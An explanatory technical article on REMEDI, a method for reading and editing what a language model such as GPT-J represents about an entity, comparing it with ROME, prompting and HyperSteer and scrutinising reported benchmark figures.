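# REMEDI: reading and editing what a language model represents about an entity

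## What REMEDI is and the problem it addresses

REMEDI, short for Representation Mediation, is a method for reading and changing what a language model represents about a particular person, place or thing. It turns a short piece of text, such as "is a lawyer", into a vector, a list of numbers like those the model computes internally. Adding that vector to the model's internal representation of a person makes the model generate text as if the person were a lawyer. Comparing the vector with the representation gives an estimate of whether the model already represents the person as a lawyer. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2024) at MIT introduced the method in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* and tested it mainly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

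In one example from Hernandez and colleagues, the prompt says that Anita's legal office serves the lower Eastern Shore, then continues "Anita has the occupation of". GPT-J completed this with "a Licensed Practical Nurse", and the next sentence it generated had her practicing law for over 30 years. The sentence about the legal office probably did affect the output, but not where the model named her occupation. They call this a failure of context integration. With one sentence of biography in the prompt, GPT-J ranked the correct occupation first among 28 candidates only 55% of the time.

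In the London Bridge example, the problem comes from the model's prior knowledge rather than from a failure to use information in the prompt. Given the prompt "To cross London Bridge, one should travel to", GPT-J continued with the south bank. This is sensible, since the famous bridge is in London and the training text often mentions the two together. But a user writing about the other London Bridge, in Lake Havasu City, Arizona, needs a different continuation, and what the model learned in training biases its answer towards London. This bias does more harm when the training text was wrong or has gone out of date.

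The two failures need different repairs. Weight-editing methods such as ROME rewrite a stored fact, so they can help with London Bridge but not with Anita, because GPT-J's weights hold no false fact about her and the true one is already in the prompt. The categories overlap. In a third example, the prompt places Versace's headquarters in London, but GPT-J continues with a restaurant in Milan, where the company is actually based. That is a context integration failure, though presumably prior knowledge caused it. REMEDI changes the model's intermediate computations while it runs, without changing its weights, so it can in principle address all three examples.

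### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Given some text, a language model of this type computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words or parts of words, and the model card *GPT-J 6B* lists a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. To generate a sentence, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Between input and output, GPT-J processes the text in 28 layers. After each layer every token has its own vector of 4,096 numbers, and this vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 280 hidden states. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, write the computation as a running sum:

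h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i at layer l. The contribution of attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens, is a(i, l). The contribution of the feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time, is m(i, l). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

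Each layer adds vectors to the hidden state, so intervening by adding another vector from outside uses the same operation the model already performs. Attention runs in one direction, so a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it.

This second property makes the last token of a name a natural place to look for what the model represents about the entity. In "London Bridge", the hidden state at "London" can't depend on "Bridge", so it would be the same if the name were "London Zoo". The hidden state at "Bridge" is the first that can reflect the whole name, and every later token can use it through attention.

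Meng and colleagues found experimental support for this in GPT-2 XL, a similar model with 1.5 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 factual statements that the model completes correctly, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then repeated the noisy run with a single hidden state restored to its original value. Restoring the state at the name's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of those points. The pattern in GPT-J looked much the same.

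These are averages, with exceptions. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Electric". An editor that always intervenes at the last token will sometimes choose a token that matters less.

### What probes can and cannot establish

Researchers usually find out what a hidden state contains by probing it. They keep the language model fixed, collect hidden states from many texts with a label for each (say, whether the person is a lawyer), and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden state. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the hidden state vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers keep it simple so that its predictions depend mostly on information already laid out in the vector, rather than on an answer that a more powerful classifier might compute.

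Li and Andreas, who both worked on REMEDI, had already used probes to study entities in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). They tested two language models, BART and T5, on two kinds of text in which entities change state. Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts follow a player through a text-based game, opening chests and picking up keys. The probe had to recover each entity's current state from the hidden states of the words that describe or name it, including changes the text didn't state. For example, if a chest contains only a key and the player takes it, the chest is now empty, even though the text doesn't say so.

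For T5, the probe got every property right for 75.5% of the beakers and 96.9% of the TextWorld entities. The baselines were also high. The best probe on a model with random weights scored 64.9% and 74.5%, and guessing each entity's most common final state, without using a model, scored 81.8% in TextWorld. The gap is much clearer when the probe has to get every entity in a situation right at once. It then scored 14.3% in Alchemy and 53.8% in TextWorld, against 0.4% and 11.3% for random weights. I read this as good evidence that the models keep track of entities, but do so unreliably.

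The study also found that in Alchemy, the information was concentrated in the words about the beaker in question, and decoding from another beaker's description barely beat guessing. In TextWorld, the information was only weakly localized, and decoding from mentions of a different entity worked almost as well. The last mention of an entity gave better results than the first. The reason to prefer the last mention is even stronger in GPT-J, where an early mention cannot reflect anything that comes after it. REMEDI therefore edits the last mention of Anita's name before the model predicts an occupation.

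Even a perfectly accurate probe can detect information that the language model doesn't use, because the probe is trained to find any pattern in the hidden states that correlates with the label. Suppose an early layer computes that Anita is a lawyer, but no later layer uses the result. A probe could then decode her profession perfectly while the model still outputs "nurse", and strengthening the pattern would not change the output. Meng and colleagues list this disconnect from the model's behavior among the main limitations of probing.

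Li and colleagues tested for this problem by intervening. They took one Alchemy text that emptied the first beaker and another that emptied the second, then copied the vectors describing the second beaker from the second text's encoding into the first's. If the vectors meant what the probe suggested, the resulting mixture, which no text had produced, should describe a world with both beakers empty. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions generated from the mixture were consistent with that world, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed encodings. So the representations do affect the output, at least in this small domain. The experiment left open whether errors in a model's output come from errors in these representations.

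### One map, used to write and to read

A direct way to build an editor on this work would be to train a probe and reuse it. Hernandez and colleagues consider a probe of this form:

p(attribute | entity) = σ(h_entity · W h_attr + b)

The vector h_entity is the hidden state of the entity, and h_attr is the model's own representation of the attribute, obtained by averaging over the tokens of a phrase such as "plays the oboe". Training finds W and b, and the function σ converts the result into a probability. Because the attribute enters as text, one probe can handle any attribute that a user can put into words, whereas ordinary probing needs a separate classifier for each. But training the probe to classify doesn't guarantee that W h_attr points in a direction the model responds to.

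REMEDI trains the same components to change what the model generates. For example, given the prompt "John went to work at" and the attribute "plays the oboe", the editor computes a vector from the attribute and adds it to the hidden state of "John". Training then adjusts W and b, but not the model, to make the continuation "the concert hall" more probable. A direction that later layers don't use can't raise this probability, even if it would work well in a classifier. A label saying that John is an oboist is therefore not enough for training, because every example needs a continuation that should become likely once the attribute holds.

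REMEDI's central idea is to use the same learned map for both editing and reading. To edit, one computes the vector for "is a lawyer" and adds it to Anita's hidden state. To read, one computes the same vector but only measures how closely it aligns with the model's unedited hidden state. In the Versace example, the alignment is 0.3 for "located in London" and 0.7 for "located in Milan". Because the prompt placed the headquarters in London, these scores indicate, before the model generates any text, that its output is likely to contradict the prompt.

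A REMEDI vector that works for editing may not work for reading. Training optimizes the vectors only to push the model's output in the right direction, and a vector could do that well while looking nothing like the model's usual representation of the same fact. In GPT-J, the two are similar enough to predict errors better than chance, but far from reliably.

### The test model, the benchmark and the paper

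GPT-J is a 2021 model by Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. Its weights are public, which REMEDI requires because the method reads and overwrites hidden states in the middle of a computation. Hernandez, Li and Andreas make GPT-J the default model in *REMEDI*, their public code repository.

For facts about well-known entities, REMEDI uses CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. Each record pairs a true fact with a false one to replace it. For example, one record changes Gazi University's location from Ankara to Glasgow. False facts are useful for measuring edits because a model is unlikely to have learned them in training, so if one appears in the output, the edit very probably caused it.

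| Part of the record | Example | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Gazi University | The entity to edit |
| Prompt | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | Asks for the fact directly |
| True value | Ankara | What the edit should displace |
| New value | Glasgow | What the edit should make more probable |
| Two paraphrases | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Checks that the edit survives rewording |
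| Ten neighborhood prompts | "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" | Checks that other Ankara institutions stay in Ankara |
| Generation prompts | "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" | Checks whether longer text fits the new fact |

Such a record supplies nearly everything needed to train REMEDI. The university is the entity, "is located in Glasgow" can serve as the attribute, Glasgow is the continuation to encourage, and Ankara is the one to discourage. Anita's case doesn't require a continuation to discourage because the model has no earlier information about her to displace.

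Evan Hernandez, Belinda Z. Li and Jacob Andreas first posted the paper in April 2023 as *Measuring and Manipulating Knowledge Representations in Language Models*. They gave it its present title in May 2023 and posted the final version in August 2024, the year it appeared at COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling.

All the results come from models that are now old and small. Besides GPT-J, the authors tested GPT-2 XL and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. They acknowledge that GPT-4 already handled most of the paper's example prompts correctly without any editing, but argue that stronger models still make factual mistakes and disregard parts of their prompts, only in subtler ways and on more complicated inputs. That seems right, but REMEDI's experiments do not test those harder cases.

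## Training an editor and inserting an attribute

A REMEDI editor consists of a matrix W and an offset vector b. Training finds their values from a few thousand records, each with four parts: a prompt, the position of the entity in it, the text of the attribute, and the target word to make more probable. In the Gazi University record from CounterFact, the target word is "Glasgow". To get the attribute text, Hernandez and colleagues take one of the record's paraphrases, append "Glasgow", and keep everything after the university's name, which leaves "is headquartered in Glasgow".

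To compute h_attr, the program runs the language model on the full sentence, "Gazi University is headquartered in Glasgow", and averages the hidden states of the attribute's tokens only. Since the name comes first, these hidden states can also carry information about the university, so the same words may give a slightly different h_attr after a different name.

The editor then computes a new hidden state for the entity:

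z = h_entity + W h_attr + b

Here is the arithmetic with two dimensions instead of 4,096. Let h_entity = (1, 0) and h_attr = (2, 1), let W swap the two coordinates, and let b = (0, 1). Then W h_attr = (1, 2). Adding b gives the attribute direction, (1, 3), and adding that to h_entity gives z = (2, 3). With the same W and b, an attribute with h_attr = (0, 1) would have the direction (1, 1). The direction doesn't depend on h_entity, so the editor adds the same vector whether the entity's existing representation agrees with the attribute or contradicts it.

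To apply the edit, REMEDI runs the model on the prompt up to one chosen layer, replaces the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name with z, and then runs the remaining layers.

Training repeats this for every record and adjusts W and b according to how well the output matches the target. In GPT-J, W and b contain about 16.8 million numbers, equal to under 0.3% of the model's own parameter count. The model's parameters stay fixed, but training still takes a lot of memory because gradients have to pass backwards through the model. The public code by Hernandez and colleagues supports the larger GPT-NeoX in principle, with a warning that it is too big for most single graphics processors once gradients are included.

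### The loss

The loss is the quantity that training reduces. REMEDI's has three terms:

L = L_target + λ1 L_prior + λ2 L_KL

L_target = −log p(target word | prompt, h_entity = z)

L_prior = log p(old value | prompt, h_entity = z)

L_KL = the sum of D_KL(edited predictions ‖ original predictions) over the tokens between the entity and the target word

The constants λ1 and λ2 set how much the second and third terms count.

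The target term trains the editor to make "Glasgow" probable. Without it, an editor could score well by suppressing "Ankara" and not replacing it with any particular city.

The prior term penalizes the old value. Probabilities add up to one, so raising Glasgow's probability far enough lowers Ankara's anyway, but without the prior term an edit could raise Glasgow to 30% and leave Ankara more likely at 40%. The term matters most for entities with strong associations from training, such as London Bridge.

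The third term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It discourages edits that make the model predict the target word everywhere. In "Anita has the occupation of", the word "attorney" should become likely after "of", but the predictions after "has" and "the" should hardly change. The term doesn't cover text after the target word, and no part of the loss measures whether the edit preserves the model's other facts about the entity.

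The prior term has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Cutting Ankara from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and cutting it again to 0.01% lowers it by another 2.3, although neither cut changes the text much. Raising Glasgow from 50% to nearly 100% lowers the loss by only 0.7. An earlier version of the paper by Hernandez and colleagues wrote the target and prior terms as plain probabilities, which kept the prior term between 0 and 1. Under that version, the first Ankara cut would lower the loss by only 0.009. Both versions report the same training settings and the same edited accuracies on the biography task, so the later version may have changed only how the paper writes the loss. In practice, early stopping and the KL term both limit the effect of the missing lower bound.

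### Settings and choice of layer

Hernandez and colleagues trained a separate editor on 5,000 records for each of three tasks: false facts from CounterFact, occupations from short biographies, and features of everyday concepts such as olives. They used AdamW, a standard optimization algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.001 for at most 20 passes through the data, and stopped early if the loss on held-out records did not improve for two passes.

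REMEDI uses λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 10 for CounterFact. For biographies and concepts, it uses λ1 = 0, which removes the prior term.

To choose the layer, the researchers trained an editor at every layer of GPT-J and scored each on 1,000 test records, averaging several measures of the generated text. On CounterFact, early layers consistently scored higher than later ones, and they chose layer 1. On biographies and concepts, scores were roughly equal across the early and middle layers, and they chose layer 12. They reason that an edit has to come early to override knowledge from training. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that, in GPT-2 XL, processing at the last token of a name matters most in the middle layers. An edit at layer 1 comes before that processing, while a later edit has to override its results.

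The 1,000 records came from the same held-out set as the final test, so the reported scores are probably slightly too high. The effect should be small where the curve is flat.

### The length of the edit vectors

In the two-dimensional example, the direction (1, 3) is about three times as long as the state it modifies. In GPT-J, the attribute directions are also much longer than the entity's hidden state on CounterFact and the concept task, and the edited state is sometimes more than twice as long as the original. But on biographies, the directions are much shorter than the hidden states.

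Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the edited state vector may need a large norm for later layers to attend to it. The loss rewards the editor for making the model write about the attribute, not for merely encoding it, so a direction may include some emphasis as well as the attribute itself.

They also doubt that the edited states are abnormal for the model, because the lengths of states vary so much between inputs. The average length of an entity state is over 1,500 on biographies and under 100 on CounterFact. This evidence is weaker if the lengths were measured at the edited layers, which are layer 12 for biographies and layer 1 for CounterFact, because hidden states can grow as each layer adds to them. A better test would compare edited and unedited states for similar entities at the same layer.

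### Inserting occupations

The biography test uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 397,000 short professional biographies collected from the internet, each labeled with the person's occupation. Hernandez and colleagues took one sentence from each biography they used. They skipped the first sentence, which often states the occupation, and reduced each name to a first name without titles such as "Dr.". The model had to pick the occupation from 28 candidates.

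The attribute vector comes from the biographical sentence. When that sentence is also in the prompt, the editor only moves information the model already has about the person to the last mention of the name.

On 5,000 test records, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 55% to 71%. With the sentence removed from the prompt and no edit, accuracy was 5%, close to the 3.6% expected from random guessing. Supplying the sentence only through the edit raised it to 66%, higher than the 55% GPT-J reached with the sentence in its prompt and no edit. The editor was trained only on prompts without a biography, but it also worked on prompts that included one.

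| Model | Biography in prompt: unedited | Biography in prompt: edited | No biography in prompt: unedited | No biography in prompt: edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 7.9% | 8.4% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-J | 55% | 71% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 71% | 72% | 4% | 64% |

Llama 2 already used the biographies about as well as the edited GPT-J did. Adding the edit raised its accuracy by one point, which could be chance with 5,000 records. Supplying the biography through the edit instead of the prompt lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 71% to 64%, though the same change helped both older models. Hernandez and colleagues describe REMEDI as generally more effective in larger models, but this test doesn't show that. With a biography in the prompt, the edit adds half a point in the smallest model, 16 points in the middle one, and one point in the largest. If a model uses its prompt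 well, it is simpler to put the fact there.

The edit also affected fluency, which they measured by the variety of short word sequences in the output, so repetitive text scores low. GPT-J's score hardly changed when the biography was in the prompt (593.3 to 593.2). Llama 2's fell from 491.3 to 457.1, a noticeable drop for a one-point gain in accuracy.

Even on GPT-J, some of the 16-point gain may come from the editor learning how this dataset labels people, rather than from repairing a failure of context integration. The editor was trained on 5,000 biographies labeled with the correct occupation, while the unedited model was given no examples. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on the same biographies or a prompt with a few solved examples, either of which would help separate the two effects.

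Individual outputs show both the benefit of the edit and its errors. Emily's biography says she specializes in pediatric trauma and the reconstruction of limbs. GPT-J described her as a physical therapist before the edit and as a surgeon after it. Mason's biography says he graduated from a school of dentistry, but after the edit GPT-J described him as an attorney with a law degree from the University of Michigan. It described Ronald, who writes about the Civil War, as a professor of psychology, which the authors count as a partial success because they take him to be a professor of history. It described Joy, who teaches in women's and ethnic studies programs, as a professor of psychology, sociology, anthropology, English and so on without end.

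The authors say wrong edits like Mason's are rare but give no count, and 29% of the edited predictions were still wrong. They note that GPT-J sometimes repeats itself even without an edit. Joy's list also starts after the target word, in text that the KL term doesn't cover.

### Redefining an olive

The third task tests what else changes when the editor adds a feature to a common noun. If an olive is made of metal, it should also be hard and shiny, and probably not edible. The data come from the McRae norms, in which groups of thirty people listed typical features of 541 concepts. Hernandez and colleagues used these lists to estimate which features tend to occur together, then added a feature to a concept that lacked it and measured how the probabilities of other features changed.

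| | Unedited | Feature stated in the prompt | REMEDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in correlated features, percentage points | – | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| Change in the concept's original features | – | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Change in random features | – | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Correlation with human data, correlated features | .11 | .16 | .29 |
| Correlation with human data, original features | .26 | .25 | .19 |

REMEDI raised correlated features by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 0.4 when the prompt only stated that the olive is made of metal. Random features barely changed, so the edit doesn't just make every description more likely.

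The comparison favors REMEDI, however, because of how the authors built the training records. Each record inserted one of two features that tend to occur together and used a word from the other as the target. This trained the editor on the behavior the test measures, though on other pairs, while prompting involved no such training. The result shows that an affine map can learn these associations and apply them to new pairs, but not that they follow automatically from inserting a fact.

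The olive's original features changed by an average of 0.5 points, but some rose or fell by much more, with a standard deviation of 3.6. Their correlation with the human ratings fell from .26 to .19. Part of this fall is expected from a good edit, since the raters were describing ordinary olives and a metal one shouldn't be edible. The rest may be damage to features that had no reason to change, but the correlation can't show how much of the fall comes from each.

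### Training data and larger editors

The main practical limitation, which Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge, is that the user needs training data from the same domain as the edits. An editor can handle attributes absent from its training records, but someone who wants to edit the side effects of drugs, for example, would first need thousands of records, each with a prompt, an entity, an attribute and a target word. For a handful of edits, writing a sentence in the prompt is much less work.

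One response is to train a larger editor on far more varied descriptions. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to turn a user's description, such as "references to legal terminology", into a steering vector, which is added to another model's hidden states to change its behavior. Unlike a REMEDI editor, the best version also takes in the other model's hidden states for the user's prompt, so the vector can differ from one prompt to the next.

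They trained it on about 16,000 descriptions and tested it with two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Another model, GPT-4o mini, gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for following the user's prompt, expressing the description and reading fluently. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one grade is low.

| | 2B, seen descriptions | 2B, unseen descriptions | 9B, seen descriptions | 9B, unseen descriptions |
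| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

HyperSteer did about as well as prompting on descriptions from its training set. It did clearly worse on new ones, but still better than ReFT-r1, the strongest earlier steering method in the comparison. ReFT-r1 trains a separate vector for every description and scored 0.509 on the smaller model and 0.630 on the larger. As Sun and colleagues added training descriptions, HyperSteer's scores on unseen descriptions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training descriptions. Removing its access to the user's prompt, which makes it more like REMEDI, lowered its score on unseen descriptions from 0.608 to 0.373 on the smaller model.

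Broad training data can replace much of the work for each new attribute, but the trained network is much larger. The largest HyperSteer network has almost as many parameters as the 2-billion-parameter model it steers, and over a hundred times as many as a REMEDI editor for GPT-J. HyperSteer also steers the content of a whole answer, adding its vector at every token, while REMEDI gives one attribute to one entity.

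*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models and measured side effects much more broadly, including on knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. Any method of steering through hidden states that made a model express the requested concept more strongly than prompting did also caused more side effects overall.

HyperSteer fits this pattern. On English prompts with the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept score by 1.25 points out of 2, while prompting raised it by 1.08. But it also lowered the relevance of the answers to the user's question by 0.44 points, compared with 0.04 for prompting. On the smaller model, it did worse than prompting on both measures. With prompts in four other languages, HyperSteer kept 57% of its overall benefit on the smaller model and 76% on the larger one, while prompting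 kept 100% and 95%. HyperSteer did better on data efficiency, keeping much of its effect when trained on only a few examples per concept.

Yang and colleagues used a smaller version of HyperSteer, with four layers instead of 22 and 500 concepts instead of 16,000. A much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the steering prompts. A full-size HyperSteer might narrow the gap. Yang and colleagues did not test REMEDI, and their tasks do not involve facts about particular entities, so their result is only indirect evidence about REMEDI. But the result agrees with the Llama 2 result on biographies, where putting the information in the prompt was already hard to beat.

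## How REMEDI's edits compare with ROME's

Prompting is less reliable when the new fact contradicts what the model learned in training. When Hernandez and colleagues stated false facts from CounterFact in the prompt, GPT-J preferred the new value only 80% of the time. ROME and REMEDI both do much better, and they work in similar ways. Each finds a vector that makes the model predict the new value and introduces it at the last token of the entity's name. ROME edits the weights so that the model produces the vector whenever the name appears, while REMEDI adds the vector directly to the model's representation for a single run.

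### How ROME writes a fact

ROME treats a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. The first of the layer's two matrices, together with a nonlinear function, turns a token's hidden state into a longer vector, the key. The second matrix, called M here to distinguish it from REMEDI's W, multiplies the key to produce the value. The layer then adds this value to the hidden state. On this view, the last token of "Gazi University" produces a key, and M turns it into a value from which later layers can derive that the university is in Ankara. ROME changes M so that the same key produces a value for Glasgow.

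ROME first computes the key. The hidden state at "University" also depends on any text before the name, so Meng and colleagues place the name after 50 short random texts, run the model on each, and average the keys to get k*.

The second step is to find the new value, v*. ROME optimizes a vector so that the model predicts "Glasgow" after "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" when that vector replaces the layer's output at the end of the name. A KL term keeps the predictions after "Gazi University is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats Gazi University as a university. The weights don't change during this search.

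The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

M_new = M + Λ (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − M k*) / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)

Multiplying M_new by k* gives exactly v*. Of all the matrices that do this, M_new disturbs the other stored pairs least, measured by squared error. The matrix C describes how keys usually vary, and Meng and colleagues estimate it once from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added part is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

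The formula also shows how an edit can spread to other entities. Suppose C is the identity matrix, k* = (1, 0), and the edit must change the layer's output for Gazi University by a vector d. The output for any other key then changes by d times that key's first number. If the Turkish Historical Society had the key (0.6, 0.8), the layer's output for it would change by 0.6d, while the output for an entity with the key (0, 1) would stay the same.

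### What each method changes and costs

| | ROME | REMEDI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | One matrix in one feed-forward layer | One token's hidden state at one layer |
| How long it lasts | Every later input, until someone restores the weights | One run of the model |
| Cost of a new fact | A new optimization through the model, then one matrix update | One run of the model on the attribute text, then a vector addition at each use |
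| Training set | None, apart from the text used to estimate C | Thousands of records from the same domain |
| Can correct a misread prompt | No | Yes, some of the time |

ROME solves a new optimization problem for each fact, while REMEDI learns one map that predicts a suitable vector from the attribute's text. Training that map can require up to 100,000 examples, so REMEDI saves computation only if the user makes many edits.

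The permanence of ROME's edits is useful when a fact is out of date, but it is a problem when the fact applies to only one prompt. ROME could write "Anita is an attorney" into GPT-J, but the key depends mainly on the name, so the model would probably treat other people called Anita as attorneys too.

However, REMEDI can edit only an entity that the prompt names. The prompt "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" doesn't mention the Space Needle, so REMEDI can't edit the Space Needle there. Meng and colleagues found that the model stores a fact separately in each direction, so ROME can change the answer to this prompt, but only with a separate edit.

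### The CounterFact results

Hernandez and colleagues tested the CounterFact editor on 5,000 held-out records with five measures:

- Efficacy is the percentage of records for which the model finds the new value more probable than the old one. In Meng and colleagues' tests, unedited GPT-J scores 16.3.
- Neighborhood is the percentage of prompts about similar entities for which the model still finds the true value more probable than the new one.
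- Consistency compares text generated about the entity with Wikipedia text about other entities that really have the new attribute. It counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.
- Fluency is the same measure of varied word sequences as on the biographies.
- Essence compares what the model writes after "Gazi University is" before and after the edit, using the same word comparison as consistency.

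| GPT-J | Efficacy | Neighborhood | Consistency | Fluency | Essence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100 | 33.6 | 598.8 | 24.8 |
| Fact placed in the prompt | 80.2 | 100 | 21.6 | 591.4 | 40.5 |
| Name replaced by another entity's | 79.9 | 100 | 33.0 | 613.3 | 7.5 |
| ROME | 100 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 620.1 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 381.3 | 28.6 |

The third row replaces the name with that of an entity that already has the attribute, for example Harrods for the Versace headquarters.

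REMEDI clearly beats stating the fact in the prompt, including on the newest model tested, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Efficacy there was 98% with REMEDI and 84% with the prompt. So REMEDI helped Llama 2 when the new fact contradicted the model's prior knowledge, although it added almost nothing to the model's accuracy on biographies.

ROME scores higher than REMEDI on every measure except neighborhood. Hernandez and colleagues describe ROME's text as slightly more consistent, but the gap of 9.4 points is nearly as large as REMEDI's lead over the prompt. They also write that ROME changes facts about related entities roughly 21% of the time, whereas REMEDI never does.

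ROME lowers GPT-J's neighborhood score by three or four points. Meng and colleagues report 83.0 before any edit and 78.9 after ROME. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same on another set of facts, 82.4 before and 79.5 after. The 21% is a misreading that comes from subtracting ROME's score from 100, which includes the roughly 17% of prompts that GPT-J gets wrong without any edit. The number of changed answers could be higher than the drop in score, since some may have changed for the better, but the table doesn't show that. Fine-tuning scores 10.6, which is serious damage on any reading.

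REMEDI's score of 100 follows from how people use it. The user applies the edit to Gazi University and not to the Turkish Historical Society, so the model's answers about the society can't change. On the scale that Meng and colleagues use, this would score about 83. A ROME user could also keep those answers unchanged by subtracting the rank-one matrix before asking about anything else. REMEDI makes this switching much more convenient, but the score doesn't show that its edits are more precise than ROME's.

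The score of 100 also doesn't cover prompts that mention both entities. Wang and colleagues tested such prompts by putting the false statement before each neighborhood question. GPT-J's score fell from 82.0 to about 62 even without an edit, and it was 30.4 with a ROME edit. A REMEDI edit to the first entity could affect the second in the same way, because later tokens can attend to the edited state.

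### Damage that the neighborhood score misses

ROME does much more harm than REMEDI does to other facts about the edited entity. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-J about attributes unrelated to the edit, such as the color of the Eiffel Tower after ROME had changed its location to New York. The true answer was more probable than the edited value in 79.7% of cases before the edit and in 11.9% afterwards. The edited model tends to answer "New York" even when the question is about color.

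They trace much of this to attention. After an edit, some attention heads (the units that bring in information from other tokens) put too much weight on the last token of the edited name. Restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers reduced the probability of the wrong answer by 54% on one of their two tests and 90% on the other.

This result applies to REMEDI only by analogy, but there is reason to expect a similar problem. REMEDI's long edit vectors may also draw extra attention, and its loss has no equivalent of ROME's "is a" term. On essence, the only one of the five measures that covers the entity's other attributes, REMEDI scores lower (24.8) than ROME (27.0) and fine-tuning (28.6).

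The failures that Hernandez and colleagues list for famous entities fit this pattern:

| Inserted attribute | GPT-J's text after the edit |
| --- | --- |
| Wiener schnitzel is from Japan | Wiener schnitzel is a Japanese anime series |
| London's twin city is Munich | London is a city in Munich, and Munich's capital |
| *My Name Is Earl* came out on CBS | The series ran from 1972 to 1973 and was the first in color |
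| Viktor Klonaridis plays quarterback | The word "quarterback", repeated |

In the schnitzel example, the model's output reflects "Japanese" but not the food. Adding such a long vector as early as layer 1 may leave too little of "Wiener schnitzel" for later layers to recognize.

Some changes to other facts are reasonable. After REMEDI changed Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J called him a composer born in Venice, which is false but fits the new profession. Similarly, after Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine. A low essence score can't distinguish this kind of adjustment from the loss of the schnitzel.

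### How much of the task is copying a word?

CounterFact's attribute texts, such as "is headquartered in Glasgow", contain the word that efficacy measures. An editor could therefore score well by learning to copy that word into the output, without representing anything about headquarters. Copying isn't trivial for GPT-J, since the prompt baseline also contains the word and scores only 80.2, but REMEDI could have learned to do it from its 5,000 training records.

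Hernandez and colleagues checked whether the editor had merely memorized its training attributes. Efficacy was 99.5% on the 3,311 test records whose attribute text also appeared in training, and 95.5% on the 1,689 whose text did not, so the editor handles new attribute texts. But an attribute counted as seen only if its whole text matched exactly, and CounterFact draws on only 749 different values. Many "unseen" attributes probably end in a city or language that appeared in training as part of another phrase.

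The biography task is better evidence against simple copying, since a sentence about pediatric trauma and limb reconstruction doesn't contain the word "surgeon".

### Differences between the paper's versions

Some of the figures in the comparison changed between the 2023 version of the paper by Hernandez and colleagues and the final one:

| | Fluency, 2023 | Fluency, 2024 | Consistency, 2023 | Consistency, 2024 |
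| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REMEDI | 486.0 | 598.8 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| Fact placed in the prompt | 493.2 | 591.4 | 18.9 | 21.6 |
| Name replaced | 536.2 | 613.3 | 31.1 | 33.0 |
| ROME | 620.1 | 620.1 | 43.0 | 43.0 |

In the paper's 2023 version, REMEDI's text was less fluent than text generated from the prompt and less consistent than text generated by replacing the entity's name. In the final 2024 version, REMEDI is slightly ahead on both. That version still contains some of the older results. In its breakdown by attribute type, fluency is 474.5 for seen attributes and 508.6 for unseen ones, which average to 486.0 when weighted by the number of records.

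A change in how the program generates text could explain the difference, though this is a guess. The final version samples from the five most probable tokens, which usually gives less repetitive text than always taking the most probable one.

ROME's figures did not change. Its fluency and consistency scores are identical to those that Meng and colleagues published for GPT-J, although Meng and colleagues used 2,000 test records rather than 5,000. Its efficacy and neighborhood scores differ from theirs by 0.1 and 0.2 points. Hernandez and colleagues may have copied the two identical figures instead of generating new text. On consistency, ROME also scores ten points above the replaced name, which the paper treats as a realistic upper bound. The identical figures and the high consistency score suggest that ROME and REMEDI may have had different generation settings, so ROME's lead in fluency and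 consistency is uncertain. Its small lead in essence is a little more certain, because Meng and colleagues did not measure essence and the figure can't come from their paper.

### When the editor decides for itself

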